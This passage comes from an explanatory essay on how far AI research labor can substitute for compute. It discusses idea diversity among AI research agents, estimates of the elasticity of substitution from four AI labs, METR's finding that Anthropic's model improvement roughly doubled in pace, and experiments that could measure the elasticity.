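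Rewording a request has a more doubtful effect. When Schaeffer's team asked for startling imagery or told the models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be due to chance. Variety increased much more when measured with embeddings, so a lab that relied on them might think it had solved the problem when its agents were mostly putting the same ideas in different words.

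More varied ideas can also lead to better results when agents carry them out. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analyzed 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions. It measured diversity by the kinds of model an agent planned to train in its first five ideas, and found a correlation of 0.57 between diversity and success. Stronger language models had both more varied ideas and better results, which could explain much of the correlation. So the researchers also changed the prompts on 22 of the tasks to ask for similar ideas instead of encouraging varied ones, and performance dropped. The software around the language model also affected how varied the ideas were. With one framework, two kinds of model made up 70% of o3's first ideas, while with another it took four kinds to reach 68%.

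*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends combining models with different training data or architectures, because it expects their errors to be far less correlated than those of copies playing different roles. Kim's results suggest that models from different companies may not differ enough for this to work, and in Tang and Yang's data, mixing models helped only about as much as mixing agent frameworks. Labs could train models to differ, but a company that wants the best possible researcher has little reason to train a worse one for variety unless the gain to the team is clear.

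Training can also broaden the ideas of a single model. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose training exposed it to unfamiliar choices early on. Its coverage of seven kinds of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 means an even spread, equivalent to covering about 1.4 more kinds. However, a model could cover all seven while repeating itself within each. Training can also easily narrow a model's ideas, as it did with Si's Qwen model. That model's average result improved but its best did not, because simple ideas that reliably worked earned more reward than ambitious ones that often failed. Early on, the team tried penalizing similar ideas, saw no clear gain, and soon stopped.

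Human researchers' ideas also overlap, because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and follow the same fashions. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening, and that companies' research was narrower than universities'. Estimates of how much each additional human researcher contributes therefore already reflect a good deal of duplication. Replacing people with AI would make duplication worse only if AI researchers repeat each other more than people do, or if there are so many of them that even a modest tendency to repeat uses up the available ideas. The small gap Tang and Yang found is mild evidence against the first possibility. The second is harder to rule out, because a lab that grows from a thousand people to a million AI copies would depend on far rarer ideas than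 these studies looked for.

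## Estimates of the elasticity from four AI labs

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from single tasks, individual inventions or experiments with ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for whole AI labs, using data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their estimate was about 2.6 when they counted raw computation, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes, but about zero when they counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

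### How prices reveal σ

None of these labs varied its labor and compute to see what would happen. Whitfill and Wu instead rely on an assumption about how companies spend money. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy labor and compute until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of progress. If compute then gets cheaper, the lab shifts toward compute, and the shift is larger the more easily compute can replace labor. For a CES function, this gives

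$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. When wages double relative to compute prices, compute per employee grows sixfold if σ is 2.58, twofold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero. σ is therefore the slope of a line through the data. Each lab gets its own constant, so lasting differences between labs don't affect the slope.

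The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI in its early years, and from job postings and salary websites where those lack data. Compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using.

The figures for research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio may be far too low, since another estimate is that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. But if the ratio is wrong by the same proportion every year, the error changes only the constant, not the estimate of σ. That estimate would be biased only if the true ratio changed over time.

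### Raw compute or frontier-sized experiments

With raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. The frontier version replaces research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version gives an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is less than one standard error from zero.

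The two versions were bound to put σ on opposite sides of 1, because the price of compute fell, the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, and the labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and the largest training run grows fivefold. A frontier-sized experiment then costs 2.5 times as much. In the version that prices compute, the lab spends a larger share of its budget on an input that got cheaper, so it must have used compute in place of labor, and σ is above 1. The other version prices frontier-sized experiments, which take a larger share of the budget even though they got more expensive. The lab must therefore have found them hard to replace, and σ is below 1.

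In the earlier formula for useful experimentation, E = K/T^s, the raw-compute version sets s to 0 and the frontier version sets it to 1. So the disagreement is mostly about whether research needs more compute as models grow, and only indirectly about how well thinking replaces experiments. Choosing an s between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, because at some value in that range the price of useful experimentation rose at the same rate as wages, and no value of σ can then explain why labs shifted their budgets toward it. They probably had other reasons to buy compute, such as a large increase in investment and the discovery that larger models were far more useful.

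Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the slope. The slope dropped from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against raw compute. But the test is less informative than it looks, because research compute in their data is always a third of training compute. Adding training compute therefore lets the regression predict research compute almost perfectly, and only headcount is left to explain. The frontier version in effect tests whether labs with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages were high relative to compute prices, and there is no sign that they did. The fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make this estimate badly wrong.

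### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Readers of an early draft on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute had fallen much faster than chip prices. Whitfill and Wu agreed and adjusted the price, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. The raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so it is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

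The adjustment seems incomplete, however, because it changes only the price of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute costs half as much, but the lab also gets twice as much of it from the same chips, so the model requires the same correction to compute per employee. If all the quantities followed steady trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that compute per employee grew about fourfold a year, while wages rose about 70% a year relative to compute prices. These trends allow a rough estimate of the elasticity under the full correction.

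| Assumed yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | σ, correcting only the price | σ, correcting price and quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2.8-fold (doubling every eight months) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 1.3 |

With the full correction, faster algorithmic progress brings the estimate closer to 1 but never below it. The 0.89 estimate is therefore poor evidence that labor and compute are complements. The size of the correction is also uncertain, since Epoch AI reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of algorithmic progress nearly tenfold.

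In the frontier version, none of this matters, because better algorithms make the experiment and the frontier model more efficient by the same factor, and the two gains cancel out. A lab could avoid this cancellation by keeping its best model at a fixed level of ability. It could then train each new version with less compute and run more and more near-frontier experiments on the same chips. This works only as long as the lab can keep learning useful things from models of that ability.

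As the first section explained, research effort can keep growing on fixed hardware, whatever σ is, if better algorithms increase AI labor and experiments in the same proportion. But the two may grow at different rates, because AI labor depends on how efficiently models run, while most experiments depend on how efficiently models are trained. σ matters when one kind of efficiency would accelerate by itself and the other wouldn't.

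Suppose λ is 0.8, as in the earlier example, and φ is 0.7 for the efficiency of AI labor but only 0.1 for the efficiency of experiments, because the difficulty of finding improvements rises much faster for training. Then φ + λ is 1.5 for AI labor and 0.9 for experiments. If σ is above 1, the lab can rely on its fast-growing labor and progress becomes explosive. If σ is below 1, the slow improvement in experiments limits overall progress and the acceleration fades. If φ for experiments were 0.4 instead of 0.1, both sums would exceed 1 and progress would become explosive in either case.

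### Why these data can't show σ falling

When Whitfill and Wu restrict the sample to 2020 and later, their raw-compute estimate of σ drops from 2.58 to 1.49, which looks like a fall. But the restricted sample has only 16 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and the standard error is 0.67, so the true value could easily still be 2.58. Even the full sample has only 27 observations. A fall in σ would bend the line through them, but with so few noisy points, a bend is very hard to distinguish from an error in a few of the wages.

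Changes in how labs pay for labor and compute could also produce a false trend. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay for the labs and years without financial statements. Most pay at the leading labs now comes as equity, whose value has risen enormously since 2017. If total pay at every lab had grown 20% a year faster than the wages in the data, the steady trends above would give a σ of 1.9 instead of 2.58. If the gap opened only after 2020, σ would seem to fall when it hadn't. Compute prices have a similar problem, since large labs get bulk discounts and buy from cloud companies that are also their investors. Labs may also have bought chips to serve customers, or to have them ready for AI researchers later, and the model includes neither motive.

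Like Davidson's evidence about near-frontier experiments, the data come from years when compute per researcher was rising, and automation would lower it. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025. In the earlier function whose savings are capped at 10, σ is 2.58 when labor per unit of compute is 0.18. It falls to 1 at 0.39, when labor has slightly more than doubled relative to compute. So even if 2.58 were exactly right for the years up to 2024, σ could fall below 1 soon after labs automate research.

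### Faster progress in 2026

By 2026, AI labor had become plentiful enough to affect how labs use their chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, reports the hundredfold rise in coding inference's share of research compute mentioned earlier. Over the same six months, token use by AI agents at the company grew about 22-fold.

The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it grew from 0.1% to 10%, other uses lost only about a tenth of the research compute. Labs would spend a larger share on labor if labor got cheaper and σ was above 1, but the figure leaves out salaries. The new AI labor may have replaced human labor instead of experiments, or researchers may have started using agents once the agents worked well enough. Estimating σ would require data on combined spending on staff and inference, spending on experiments, and the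 fall in the price of a given amount of thinking. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what labs spend on research inference. OpenAI adds that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own.

There is more direct evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9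 with other ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but compute for experiments is a separate input. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli's calculation can't be used to estimate σ because it uses a Cobb–Douglas function, which assumes that σ is 1, with exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on that function.

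The table shows how much effective labor would have to grow to double the pace of software progress under the CES function with equal weights.

| Growth in experimental compute | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2-fold | 4.0-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |

If compute hadn't grown, a precise measurement of labor would be enough to determine σ. With even 50% more compute, the three cases are almost the same. Compute probably did grow, since Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding it faster than the world as a whole. The growth in labor is not known precisely either. Cunningham and colleagues cite one survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and another in which Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times, which they consider an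 overestimate. METR's result therefore fits any σ in the table.

Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence against a ceiling close to today's pace. But at σ = 0.71, the ceiling in the earlier example is 5.7 times the starting pace, so a lab could much more than double its pace before compute stopped it from accelerating further.

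Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. The threshold applies only if the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. But if labor and compute are complements, the effects of automation and compute growth are hard to separate, because better AI researchers are a reason to buy more compute.

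### Is a static function the right model?

Some critics think the debate relies too much on the CES function. The function describes how much research a lab gets from its labor and compute at a given time, but a software intelligence explosion depends on how discoveries affect later research. A lab might gain little this month from ten times as many researchers, and still find algorithms that make the same chips and researchers much more productive next year.

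This is a good reason not to predict the future directly from σ, but it doesn't justify dropping the CES function, which Whitfill and Wu already use within an equation for the growth of algorithms. The harder problem is that the function treats labor as a quantity, so it can't represent a researcher who sees something that no number of weaker researchers would see. In TasteVal, better judgment rather than more of it produced most of the savings in compute. The function also leaves out waiting time. A million researchers can't finish a three-week training run in a day, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

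Cunningham and colleagues say the form of the production function isn't obvious, and propose measuring how research effort responds to better AI without specifying that function. In their rough calibration, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, research effort would have risen by only about 9% per point. The response has probably been growing as AI takes on more of the work. But σ, the elasticity of substitution, is still useful for forecasting how quickly a shortage of experiments would weaken the response, which can't be determined from today's response alone.

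### Tests that could detect a fall

The survey of research managers described in the first section would give an estimate of σ without price data. σ is 1 if the gain from doubling both researchers and compute equals the product of the gains from doubling each alone. If the joint gain is larger than that product, labor and compute are complements, and if it is smaller, they are substitutes.

Doubling is too small a change for this to work well. With equal weights and constant returns to scale, the CES function gives the following multipliers for research output when only labor grows.

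| σ | Labor doubled | Labor increased tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

A manager can't be expected to tell a 38% gain from a 41% gain. The answers for a tenfold increase are much further apart, but few managers have experienced one, so most would be guessing.

A randomized experiment would avoid the guesswork. A lab could randomly assign teams to have normal resources, ten times the labor, ten times the compute, or ten times both. Suppose the output of otherwise identical teams typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. The lab would then need about 60 teams in total to distinguish a σ of 0.71 from 1 by two standard errors. If it doubled the inputs instead of multiplying them by ten, it would need about 7,000. Even 60 human teams would be very expensive, so the lab would probably have to use AI agents.

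To detect a fall in σ, the lab would repeat the experiment after its ratio of labor to compute had risen, and estimate σ separately each time. Because both estimates are uncertain, each round would need about twice as many teams to detect a drop from 1 to 0.71. Later rounds may need even more teams, because once labor is very abundant, extra labor adds little at any σ below 1, and the differences the lab is looking for get smaller.

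The lab would also have to hold other conditions constant between rounds. If a newer model did the work in the second round, a change in σ could come from the model's abilities rather than the larger amount of labor, so some teams should keep using the old model. Copies that repeat each other's ideas would make σ look lower than it is, so the lab would have to count distinct ideas as well as copies. Teams would need time to adapt. If Jones is right that substitution gets easier as people find new techniques, a two-week experiment would give a lower σ than a six-month one, and a lab that compared the two could mistake the effect of the experiment's length for a change in σ over time.
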